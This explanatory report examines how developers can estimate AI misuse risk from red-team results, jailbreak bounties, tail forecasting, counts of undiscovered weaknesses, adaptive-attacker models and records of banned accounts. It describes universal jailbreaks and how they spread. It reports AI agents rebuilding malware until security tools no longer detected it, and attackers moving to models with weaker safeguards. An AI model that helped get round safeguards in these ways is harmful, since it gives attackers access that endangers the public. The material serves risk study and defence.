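Testers usually have better information than attackers, and more skill, as Clymer and colleagues recommend. In the private test, Anthropic selected people partly for their experience, explained how the system worked and told them which answers had passed. A novice trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they were right. Anthropic also left its public system unchanged all week. In normal use, it could investigate people who keep setting off the classifiers and fix any weakness they had found. If testers have all these advantages, the rule of three overstates the danger from an average attacker.

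Attackers have advantages of their own, including greater numbers and more time. If Anthropic had closed its public challenge after five days, it would have reported that no one had passed. Real attackers have no deadline, and they can wait for someone to publish a better technique.

Pay affects what testers look for. Sharma and colleagues point out that participants qualified for payment once an answer contained half the detail an unguarded model would give, so they had little reason to look for anything more powerful. The most successful reports mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading, for example with long answers that gained points through volume. Some of the 4,720 hours therefore went into beating the scoring system, which would not interest a real attacker. Anthropic also chose participants for their ethical judgement, which excluded the malicious attackers it most wanted to learn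 about.

Testers may also think alike. If many of them have read the same papers and try the same tricks, their failures are not independent, and 200 people provide less evidence than 200 separate trials. Statisticians often correct for this with the design effect:

*effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)*

Here *m* is the size of each group of similar trials, and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. Kaur uses the formula for test prompts written from the same template, and cautions that it is only a rough guide when combined with a bound like the rule of three. The formula can also be applied to people. If 200 testers fall into groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, they count as about 105 independent testers, and the upper bound rises from 1.5% to nearly 3%.

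A larger crowd from the same online community won't fix this, though a smaller group with different backgrounds might. Even then, the developer wouldn't know how good its testers were. Kaur suggests finding out with a positive control, in which the developer gives the red team a system with a known weakness and records how often the team finds it. The developer also needs to know how often the team "breaks" a system that is acceptably safe. Suppose a team succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails to break a system, the odds that the system is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. If the team instead succeeds against 85% of safe systems, failure reduces the odds by only a third. Publishing only the success rate against unsafe systems would hide this difference, because that rate is 90% in both cases.

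This seems to be the most useful correction, but a team that is good at finding the kind of flaw the developer planted may still be poor at finding kinds that nobody has thought of.

### Why the best attacker matters most

The calculations so far give every attacker the same chance of success. If instead 9,990 of the 10,000 attackers have no chance and the other ten have a 10% chance each, the average is still 1 in 10,000, and the chance of at least one success is 65%, close to the earlier 63%. If one attacker is certain to succeed and the rest are certain to fail, the average is the same, but the chance of at least one success is 100%.

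In the case with ten capable attackers, there is an 82% chance that a random sample of 200 people includes none of them. This is a good reason to recruit experts deliberately instead of imitating the average attacker. Even if the developer hired all ten and each made one serious effort, there would be a 35% chance that they all failed.

Anthropic's later tests contain a real example. Cunningham and colleagues report that participants in the bounty programme sent about 569,000 queries to an intermediate version of the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. A footnote adds that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result fairly described what its participants could do, but a developer who relied on it would have underestimated what other attackers could do.

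Whether one such expert is a serious threat depends on the harm. An expert at jailbreaking may know nothing about biology and have no wish to hurt anyone. For harms that take months of laboratory work, the person who can defeat the safeguards is unlikely to be the person who wants to build the weapon, but the first could still help the second by sharing the method.

### When attackers share a jailbreak

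Attackers who share jailbreaks do not succeed or fail independently. Suppose again that 10,000 attackers each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of finding a universal jailbreak. If none of them shares a discovery, one attacker on average gets unrestricted access to the model. If anyone who finds a jailbreak publishes it and the others can all use it, there is a 37% chance that nobody gets access and a 63% chance that everybody does. The average number with access rises from 1 to about 6,300.

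Expected harm rises in proportion to the number of people with access. If one in every 1,000 of them went on to carry out a successful attack, the expected number of successful attacks would rise from 0.001 with one person to 6.3 with 6,300 people.

This example is deliberately extreme. Some people who find a jailbreak will sell it to a few buyers, or keep it for themselves so that the developer doesn't notice. Publishing a method makes it easier for the developer to find and block. The number of people who benefit therefore depends on how fast the method spreads and how fast the developer responds. A test of whether people can find a jailbreak doesn't measure either of these.

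Sharing also matters for jailbreaks that work only some of the time. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic made a single universal jailbreak the goal of its private test, since a method that worked on some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues argue that universal jailbreaks are the main danger because a novice needs reliable help with many steps. Their best participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If a project had ten independent steps that each required a detailed answer, someone with a 60% chance of getting each answer would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. Their own calculation, which gives some credit for partial answers, also suggests that safeguards could reduce uplift by several orders of magnitude for long projects.

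That argument is reasonable for one person working alone with one method, but weaker for a group. Four of the private test's reports answered even the hardest question with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and more than 30 answered the easiest to that standard. Participants who pooled their reports could therefore have covered all ten questions. Many of those answers scored well because of the grading system and would have been less useful than they looked, so the pooled answers don't amount to a hidden universal jailbreak. But an evaluator who scores each person separately can miss what a group could put together.

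### Forecasting rare failures from the tail

The rule of three uses only whether each trial succeeded, so a near miss counts the same as an attempt that came nowhere close. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses near misses to predict what will happen when a model receives many more requests.

A language model's answers vary, so a request it almost always refuses may occasionally get a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call the chance of this the request's elicitation probability. This probability is tiny for most requests, and much of the risk comes from the few where it is highest. The researchers measure how the highest probabilities grow as the number of requests increases, then extend the trend to larger numbers of requests.

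The method has three steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test request, and convert it into a score, *ψ = −log(−log p)*. A higher score means a more dangerous request.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, *log(1/n) = aψ + b*, where 1/*n* is the share of requests that score at least *ψ*.
3. Extend the line to a larger *n* and convert the score back into a probability.

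The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution takes one of three standard shapes, and the researchers assume the Gumbel shape.

In an invented example, the most dangerous of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of getting a harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a 1-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). With ten times as many requests, the exponent moved from −6 to −4, a third closer to zero. On the fitted line, each further tenfold increase moves it a third of the remaining distance to zero.

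| Number of requests | Chance for the most dangerous one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 (forecast) |

A developer who sent each of the 1,000 test requests once would almost certainly have seen no harmful answer and no sign of the trend.

The researchers also forecast the chance that at least one of *n* requests gets a harmful answer, using the at-least-one formula but giving each request its own probability. They found that the total risk could be high even when no single request was likely to get one.

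To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and predicted the results for large sets from small ones. When they used 900 requests to forecast how dangerous the worst of 90,000 would be, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of set sizes and models, they were that close 72% of the time. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of just the top ten was too low 72% of the time.

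The forecasts' average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The line is fitted to only ten requests, so one unusual request can change its slope. In most of the misuse experiments, the researchers also measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of any useful answer requires sampling each request many times. A smaller experiment with useful answers gave encouraging results.

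The method takes the number of requests as an input, so a developer who expects the number of attackers to grow tenfold can multiply the requests by ten and get a new forecast without repeating the test. But the developer has to know how many requests each attacker will send. The forecasts also assume that later requests resemble the test requests and that nobody adapts. A new universal jailbreak violates both assumptions, because it replaces the old distribution of requests with a much more dangerous one. The method is therefore better suited to forecasting what more attackers will find by chance than what an inventive attacker will work out. The longest forecasts in the experiments extrapolated from 100 test requests to 500,000, while popular models receive billions of requests a day.

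### Estimating undiscovered weaknesses

Developers can also learn from a red team by counting how often its members find the same weakness. If every new report describes a weakness the developer has already seen, few easily found ones probably remain, but there are probably many more if every report describes something new.

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two samples, and the same method works with two red teams. Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses, another finds 15, and five appear on both lists. The first team found a third of what the second team found, which suggests that it found about a third of all the weaknesses. The total would then be about 60. The teams know of 30 between them, so about 30 remain. If 12 weaknesses had appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 25, with two left to find.

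A related method, the Good–Turing estimate, needs only one list. Alan Turing developed it while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. It estimates the chance that the next discovery will be of a new kind:

*chance of something new ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total discoveries*

If a red team reports 100 successful jailbreaks and 20 of them are of kinds that nobody else reported, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next successful jailbreak will be new to the developer. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this estimate to fuzzing, where a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to software to make it fail. Even when fuzzing has found no error, the estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the fuzzing program could still find one.

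Unlike fuzzers, people don't search at random. Two teams that know the same tricks will find the same weaknesses, and the large overlap will make the number of remaining weaknesses look too small. Some flaws also attract more attention than others. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) finds that in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, people rediscover severe flaws more often than others, and severe flaws also earn higher rewards. It cites earlier estimates of rediscovery rates between 1% and 9%, and a study that found higher rates. When rates vary this much between kinds of flaw, frequent rediscovery of the popular ones reveals little about how many obscure ones are left.

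Researchers have started to apply these estimates to AI, though the closest examples concern accidental failures rather than jailbreaks. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) uses Good–Turing methods to estimate how often a machine-learning system will meet conditions that its data barely covered. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that an AI system's next task will produce a kind of failure testers have not seen. This estimate stays valid even if the developer checks it after every task and stops testing as soon as it looks good enough, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence bound.

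Li and colleagues tried it on records of people using AI coding agents. At first, about 15% of sessions would have contained a new kind of failure. They needed about 3,000 sessions on average to establish that this figure had fallen below 10%. The 113 reports that Anthropic's red team submitted could support only a much looser bound. To calculate that bound, the developer would have to decide how similar two methods must be to count as one, and record which reports used the same method.

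The method also does not account for how severe a failure would be. Li and colleagues accept that no sampling method can put an upper limit on the expected harm from unseen failures if a failure too rare to detect could do unlimited damage. A low chance that the next jailbreak will be new therefore gives a developer worried about weapons some reassurance about routine abuse, but it does not rule out a new jailbreak that would let thousands of people past the safeguards.

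## How attackers change after a model is released

Statistical methods can extend a red team's result to a larger number of attackers, but they treat those attackers as random draws from a fixed population. Real attackers decide whether to attack, what to attack and which AI model to use, and they can change these decisions after a developer has finished testing. Terrorism researchers debated this problem long before anyone tested chatbots for misuse.

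### Attackers who respond to defences

By 2008, several methods for deciding which American infrastructure to protect from terrorists relied on one formula:

*risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence*

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage a successful attack would do. These terms match the basic calculation of expected harm, except that threat replaces the number of attackers and attempts.

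Cox (2008) objects in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that the formula ignores correlations between its three factors. For example, if attackers prefer weakly defended targets, a defender who makes one target less vulnerable also changes the threat to the others.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example with two possible targets, such as two port cities. An attack has a 30% chance of success in city A and a 60% chance in city B, and a successful attack on either would kill a million people. The defender can spend the whole budget on one city, which would reduce the death toll there to 100,000, or split it between them, which would reduce the toll to 200,000 in whichever city is attacked. The attacker has the resources for only one attack.

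The next table uses these numbers but adds two assumptions that Brown and Cox do not make: the attacker can see the defences and wants to kill as many people as possible.

| Defence | Expected deaths from attacking A | Expected deaths from attacking B | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300,000 | 600,000 | B |
| All on A | 30,000 | 600,000 | B |
| All on B | 300,000 | 60,000 | A |
| Split | 60,000 | 120,000 | B |

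An analyst who assumes the attacker will always target B would spend the whole budget defending B, expecting 60,000 deaths, compared with 120,000 under a split budget. But the attacker would then switch to A, and expected deaths would be 300,000. A defender who allows for this switch does best by splitting the budget.

Keeping the defences secret would not solve the problem. In Brown and Cox's version, the attacker cares only about succeeding and can find out in advance whether an attack on B would work. The attacker attacks B if it would and tries A if not. Defending B alone then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the budget saves 576,000.

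If the attacker could investigate both cities and never launched an attack that was bound to fail, the chance of an attempt would fall from 100% to 72%. Brown and Cox describe this case as the lowest risk to the defender. But by their own numbers, the chance of a successful attack would be 72%, compared with 60% for an attacker who cannot investigate at all. Harm can therefore rise even when there are fewer attempts. An AI system that helped attackers recognise hopeless plans might have this effect.

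Past success rates can also mislead a defender. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, 46% of type A attacks have succeeded but only 11% of type B attacks, even though type B is easier for both elite and ordinary attackers. The overall rates differ this way because elite attackers carried out most of the type A attacks and ordinary ones nearly all of the type B attacks. Elite attackers succeeded in half of their type A attacks and in 10 of their 11 type B attacks, while ordinary attackers succeeded in 5% and 10%. A defender who saw only the overall rates would be inclined to improve the defences against type A, which would push attackers towards type B. If all 1,100 type A attacks became type B attacks, and each group kept its type B success rate, the number of successes would rise from 505 to about 919. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by comparing the success rates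 of two kinds of misuse without knowing who had tried each one.

### Whether a probability can describe a choice

In 2008, a National Research Council committee reviewed the US government's 2006 assessment of bioterrorism risk. Experts had estimated the probability of each decision a terrorist might make, and the model treated those decisions as random events, like equipment failures. The committee argued that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

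The committee also rejected the assessment's handling of repeated attacks. It said that a first attack would change all the assumptions and values in the model, so the earlier analysis would no longer apply. It advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until its faults were corrected. Both the assessment's treatment of terrorists and its mathematical errors contributed to that advice.

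The committee's chapter *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* proposes three alternatives. One is a decision tree in which the terrorist picks the most damaging option at each step. Another uses game theory. The third has three stages: the government invests in defences that the attacker can see, the attacker chooses the most damaging attack that remains, and the government limits the damage with whatever it has already bought. The table of the two cities is a small version of the first two stages of this third alternative.

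The three-stage method is deliberately cautious, so the defender will do better than the model predicts if the attacker wants something other than maximum damage. The committee also recommended red teaming as a cheap way to learn what decision-makers have overlooked about their opponents, but noted that it only reveals vulnerabilities and does not directly help choose between defences.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defend the older approach. They consider expected consequences a useful first indicator of terrorism risk, and argue that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, whether the threat is a terrorist, an earthquake or a failing machine. After Brown and Cox criticised this view, Ezell replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove the alternatives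 would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answer that analysts cannot account for knowledge that only the attackers have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

Ezell and colleagues have a point, because probability theory allows an analyst to include the attacker's reaction. In the two-city example, an analyst who estimated a separate probability of attack for each possible defence would reach the right answer. The error comes from estimating the probability once and keeping it after the defences have changed. The alternatives also need assumptions about attackers' goals and knowledge, which may be as hard to observe as the probabilities they replace. But they require the analyst to specify how an attacker would react, which a misuse evaluation with a fixed number of attempts leaves out.

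### When better odds attract more attempts

Attackers also choose whether to attack at all. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits until the chance of success reaches some minimum, which is higher for more patient attackers. If an AI system improves everyone's chances, more people will reach their minimum, and the number of attempts will rise along with the success rate.

The effect on expected harm can be large. Suppose attackers make 40 attempts a year, each with a 0.5% chance of doing $500 million of damage, for an expected $100 million a year. The next table shows what happens if the chance of success doubles or halves. In the last column, the number of attempts also doubles or halves.

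| Chance of success | Expected harm with 40 attempts | Expected harm if attempts follow the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | $50 million | $25 million |
| 0.5% | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1% | $200 million | $400 million |

If attempts respond this way, a developer who assumes they stay constant will underestimate both the danger of a more capable model and the benefit of an effective safeguard.

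Nobody has measured how strongly the number of attempts depends on the chance of success. Righetti relied on judgement when doubling the share of STEM graduates who would try to make a virus. The effect may also be uneven. If most would-be attackers need at least a 5% chance of success before they will try, a rise from 0.5% to 1% will prompt very few new attempts, while a later rise from 4% to 6% could prompt many. A developer who had seen attempts stay flat over several releases would then have little warning of the increase.

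### Switching to a less protected model

People deterred by one AI model's safeguards may move to another model, just as the attacker in the example moves to another city.

Suppose 100 people want to carry out an attack, and each would have a 2% chance of success using a company's best model without safeguards. Safeguards cut this to 0.2%, so the expected number of successes falls from 2 to 0.2, a reduction of 90%. But an unprotected open-weight model would give each of them a 1% chance. If 60 of the 100 switch to it, the expected number of successes is 0.68, a reduction of only 66%. If all 100 switch, the reduction is 50%. Once open-weight models catch up with the company's model, the safeguards make no difference to the people who switch. The company's own safeguard test would give the same result in all of these cases.

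The threat therefore depends partly on how soon open-weight models catch up with closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured this gap for hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated attacks, which provide less evidence and weaker evidence, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had previously found a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

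Open-weight models can be released soon after the leading closed models and still be far less capable. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, was an early test of whether they would. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found it significantly less capable than the most recent leading models. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* adds that Kimi K3 still scored above GLM-5.2.

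Restricting access to the strongest closed models kept some hacking abilities out of general reach for a time in mid-2026. This complicates the argument in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) that it is no longer possible to keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious users.

The gap may be smaller for some knowledge of biology. Zhang reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model at the time on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. However, the test measured how well models answered questions, not whether they could help someone do the laboratory work.

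Attackers who switch to an open-weight model also escape most of the protections, because the developer loses control of the model once other people have copies. AISI met little resistance from safeguards when it tested recent open-weight models. The Combating Terrorism Center judges in *Guardrails Under Test* that people can probably remove the guardrails from every open-weight model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, websites that host models can take down a dangerous one, which is a significant barrier for many casual users. A takedown would not stop someone who already has a copy.

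A developer can make removing a model's safeguards less useful by never teaching the model the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered text that could help with biological threats out of the training data, which took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The University of Oxford (2025), whose researchers took part, reports that the resulting models resisted later attempts to train the knowledge back in. This is promising for any one model, but filtering would reduce the overall threat only if attackers had no equally capable, unfiltered model to use instead.

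None of these measurements shows how many attackers switch. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes between the gap between release dates, the time people take to adopt a substitute, and the time before anyone uses it in an attack. Some attackers will stay with a familiar chatbot, and others will lack the equipment or skill to run a large model themselves. The release date of a comparable open-weight model is therefore the earliest that attackers could switch to it, and many may switch later or never.

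### The falling cost of a given capability

Even if no company released an open-weight model, dangerous abilities would spread as they became cheaper to reproduce. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this in terms of compute, the computing power needed to train a model. Chips deliver more computation per dollar each year, and better algorithms need less computation to reach the same performance:

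*performance = fₐ(fₕ(investment))*

Here *fₕ* converts dollars into computation, and *fₐ* converts computation into performance. As both improve, training a model to a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys a better model, which they call the performance effect.

Suppose a model can help with a particular kind of attack once its performance passes a certain level. The largest developers reach that level first. Smaller companies follow as costs fall, and eventually individuals can afford to reach it too. By then, the largest developers have moved on to stronger models.

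The cost of training a model to a given level of performance can fall quickly. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Over roughly the same period, the computation a dollar bought on AI chips doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for this task every nine months. Together, these rates would cut the cost by a factor of about 3.6 a year, or 160 over four years, which is close to the observed fall. If the same rate applied to a language model that cost $100 million to train, matching it would cost about $2.2 million three years later. A lone novice still could not afford that, and costs may fall at a different rate for language models.

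Most attackers will never train a model. Pilz and colleagues first assume that people can use only the models they train themselves, then note that publishing a model removes this barrier for everyone. The relevant cost for an attacker is then the cost of running the model.

AISI recently measured that cost for two pairs of models, using advertised prices and tasks that both models in each pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12 and performed about as well on the short tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. An attacker with $1,000 could therefore pay for 80 tasks with Opus 4.5 or more than 3,500 with V4-Pro.

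One price was 2.5 times lower and the other 45 times lower, so these comparisons cannot support a single annual rate of decline. The larger drop also applies only to short tasks. On a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest models for hacking. But cheap attempts matter even when each one is unlikely to succeed. If a risk model limits each attacker to two attempts a year because they could afford no more when the developer tested the AI model, it could soon be badly out of date.

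### Defenders improve too

The performance effect also helps defenders. Pilz and colleagues suggest that if the largest developers always have the strongest models, they can use them to protect people from attackers with weaker ones. In cybersecurity, these developers could find software flaws before the attackers' models can exploit them. Falling costs could then raise the number of attempts while lowering their chance of success, so a developer who updated only the number of attackers would overestimate the harm.

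This works only if defenders act in time. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as a period in which defenders with access to the best systems can prepare. If a hospital needs six months to fix the flaws that a new closed model can find, an eight-month gap leaves it two months to spare, but a five-month gap gives attackers a month to use an unprotected model against it. The shorter gap that AISI measured in 2026 therefore matters even if the final balance between attack and defence stays the same.

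*Who Does Withholding Delay?* treats the outcome as an open question. The outcome depends on whether a given capability takes less effort to turn into an attack or into protection, and on how much extra defensive work people do when more of them have access to strong models. AISI's simulated networks cannot settle this, because they have no active defenders and attackers face no penalty for setting off alarms.

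Biology may favour attackers more. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a slightly weaker one. A stronger model also does not by itself stop someone from making a known virus, because the attacker needs only a fixed level of ability, however capable the defender's model is. Defenders also need to prepare physical defences in advance. In the National Academies' three-stage method, the government can respond to an anthrax attack with a vaccine only if it bought the vaccine beforehand.

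## What records of misuse show about attackers

Evaluators can check all these assumptions about how attackers behave against records of real misuse. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) describe three stages for judging how likely people are to misuse an AI system. Evaluators first ask whether the system could serve a malicious purpose at all (plausibility), and then how well it would do so (performance). Red teaming mostly addresses plausibility, while benchmarks and trials with volunteers address performance. The last stage, observed use, relies on records of what people actually do with the system.

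After a model is released, investigators look at what it is misused for, who misuses it and how often. Goldstein and Sastry imagine evaluators who expect terrorists to ask a chatbot for a new chemical weapon. Investigators might later find that terrorists use it to plan the time and place of an attack instead, or that the people asking about chemistry work for a poorly resourced state. Frequency matters too, because a single terrorist who asks once is a much smaller risk than dozens of groups that ask routinely. US government analysts made a similar mistake in the 1980s, when they worried that publishing encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide.

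Evidence of misuse can come from a company's monitoring of its users, from journalists and other outside investigators, or from incident databases. The records published in 2026 show a lot about how attackers use AI, less about who they are, and very little about how many there are.

### The 832 banned accounts

The most detailed of these records comes from Anthropic. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They left out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to compare with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of cyberattackers' tactics and techniques.

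Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three components: the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. The factors in expected harm are multiplied instead. If the score were calculated that way, someone who used Claude to write working malware but had no known victim would score zero for impact and therefore zero overall, and Anthropic would overlook a case it wants to catch. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the score shows how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. A risk model therefore cannot use it as a chance of success.

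Most of the attackers used Claude to prepare. About two-thirds wrote malware with it, while only 54 of the 832 used it for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network). Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers who use AI are becoming both more numerous and more dangerous. But the published figures are shares, so they don't show whether the number of medium-or-higher accounts rose. If more than about 520 of the 832 accounts came from the first six months, that number fell.

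Better detection could also have caused some of the rise, as the researchers admit. Suppose the attackers did not change, and Anthropic caught 200 riskier accounts and 400 others in the first half of the year. If new tools then caught 510 riskier accounts and again 400 others, the riskier share would rise from 33% to 56%. Detection of riskier accounts would have to improve about two and a half times, relative to detection of other accounts, to explain the whole rise.

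Guru and colleagues also report that requests for help finding accounts inside a compromised network rose 8.9%, while requests for help with phishing fell 8.6%. This fits their view that attackers are using AI in later stages of an attack, but better detection of those stages would produce the same pattern. More capable models could also have raised the scores, since one component of the scores is the model's own contribution.

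Running the same detection tools over stored records from both halves of the year would help separate these explanations. Comparisons with later years will be harder, because Anthropic has used the study's findings to improve its detection of the highest-risk attackers. Its next sample could look more dangerous even if attackers in general have not changed.

### Skill and the sophistication of an attack

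In Anthropic's data, the range of techniques an attacker used was only weakly linked to skill, although investigators used to treat a wide range as a sign of a skilled attacker. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Skill was also a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the rest of the risk score was 0.28, so skill accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the other components.

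The way cases were selected may have hidden part of the link. Someone who asked for help with one or two techniques and then left may have given too little detail to be included. If most such people were unskilled, the true gap between skilled and unskilled attackers would be wider than 16 to 20.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes individual operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The next table compares four of them.

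| Attackers | Motive | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| One French speaker | Political | 42 targets, with internal access to at least 14 |
| Chinese speakers, including two undergraduates | Espionage | About 50 organisations targeted |
| A Russian speaker and possibly others, with apparent links to the Russian state | Espionage | More than 20 organisations targeted |
| A Russian-speaking criminal actor | Money | About 30 AI companies attacked in about four days |

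The last column alone does not show which attacker had a state behind it. The methods were similar too. Attackers in all four operations used AI agents for much of the work, including searching for targets and breaking in. The students' group ran agents around the clock to look for unknown flaws in network equipment, and in one month the agents turned up more than a dozen possible flaws. In the Russian espionage operation, agents checked whether security products detected the malware and rebuilt it until they no longer did. The French speaker, working alone, also built a searchable database of tens of millions of stolen records to expose people linked to a political movement.

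Anthropic concludes that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". That seems right for investigators, but it is less clear that unskilled people are now running sophisticated attacks. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and some of the attackers were not beginners. One of the students had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The cases show that a very small group can do what used to take a large one, but not how much its members needed to know.

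Other evidence on beginners is mixed. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes JadePuffer, a ransomware attack in which an AI agent rewrote its own attack code in 31 seconds. A specialist at Sysdig, the security company that uncovered it, said that someone with no ransomware skills could potentially do the same. But a beginner might not be able to profit from such an attack. The AI may have made up the bitcoin address for JadePuffer's ransom, in which case the attacker could not have collected the money.

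Some thresholds describe an attacker as "low-skilled" or "expert", but a developer can no longer tell from the attacks alone whether low-skilled people are already carrying out serious ones.

The cases are more informative about how many attempts each attacker makes. A risk model that allows each attacker two attempts a year would not fit someone who attacks 30 companies in four days with the same method, adjusted slightly for each one. Such cases are probably at the high end, but they suggest that the number of attempts can grow greatly without any new attackers.

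### Accounts are not people

Guru and colleagues use "accounts" and "actors" almost interchangeably. Anthropic's September report shows that one actor can control many accounts, especially in its cases of illicit distillation, in which a company trains an AI model on another model's answers covertly and without permission. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so Chinese AI companies reached it through networks of fraudulent accounts.

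According to Anthropic, operators affiliated with Alibaba used nearly 5,000 accounts and quickly moved to another pool of accounts when Anthropic banned those accounts. Moonshot AI used 5,380 accounts, and Zhipu used 273 for one ten-day campaign. An analyst who counted each account as a separate attacker would mistake a single company for hundreds or thousands of attackers.

Counting accounts can also underestimate the number of attackers, because several parties may use the same account. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Moonshot also forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude without telling them, almost 300,000 in one ten-day period. One customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, believed that Moonshot's Kimi model was analysing surveillance footage of a targeted person. The request would appear in Anthropic's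 records under a fraudulent account, but the customer did not know that Claude was involved.

These companies wanted training data and were not trying to break into networks, so their ratio of accounts to organisations may not apply to ordinary criminals. But criminals also hide behind other people's accounts, by stealing API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a paid AI service. A stolen key gives an attacker free computing power and makes the activity look like the customer's. The French speaker in the table ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and rotated between them to blend in with the owners' traffic. People linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

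Even with perfect information, investigators would have to decide what counts as one attacker. The ShinyHunters affiliates used their own tools and working methods, but Anthropic considers them part of the same operation, so they could count as one attacker or several. Either choice can work in a risk model, as long as the estimate of attempts per attacker uses the same definition.

Zhipu's campaign is also a rare direct observation of attackers switching models. Its researchers first tried to extract hacking abilities from Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but the model's cyber safeguards degraded their results. They then moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. The case of one well-funded company can't establish what share of attackers would switch, but it shows that misuse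 of other models can rise when misuse of the best-protected model falls.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Governments and security companies see attacks from the victims' side, whichever model the attackers used. On 24 November 2026, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used agentic offensive frameworks, programs that direct AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses. Security testers originally used these frameworks to help defenders. Criminals combined them with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers, according to Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*.

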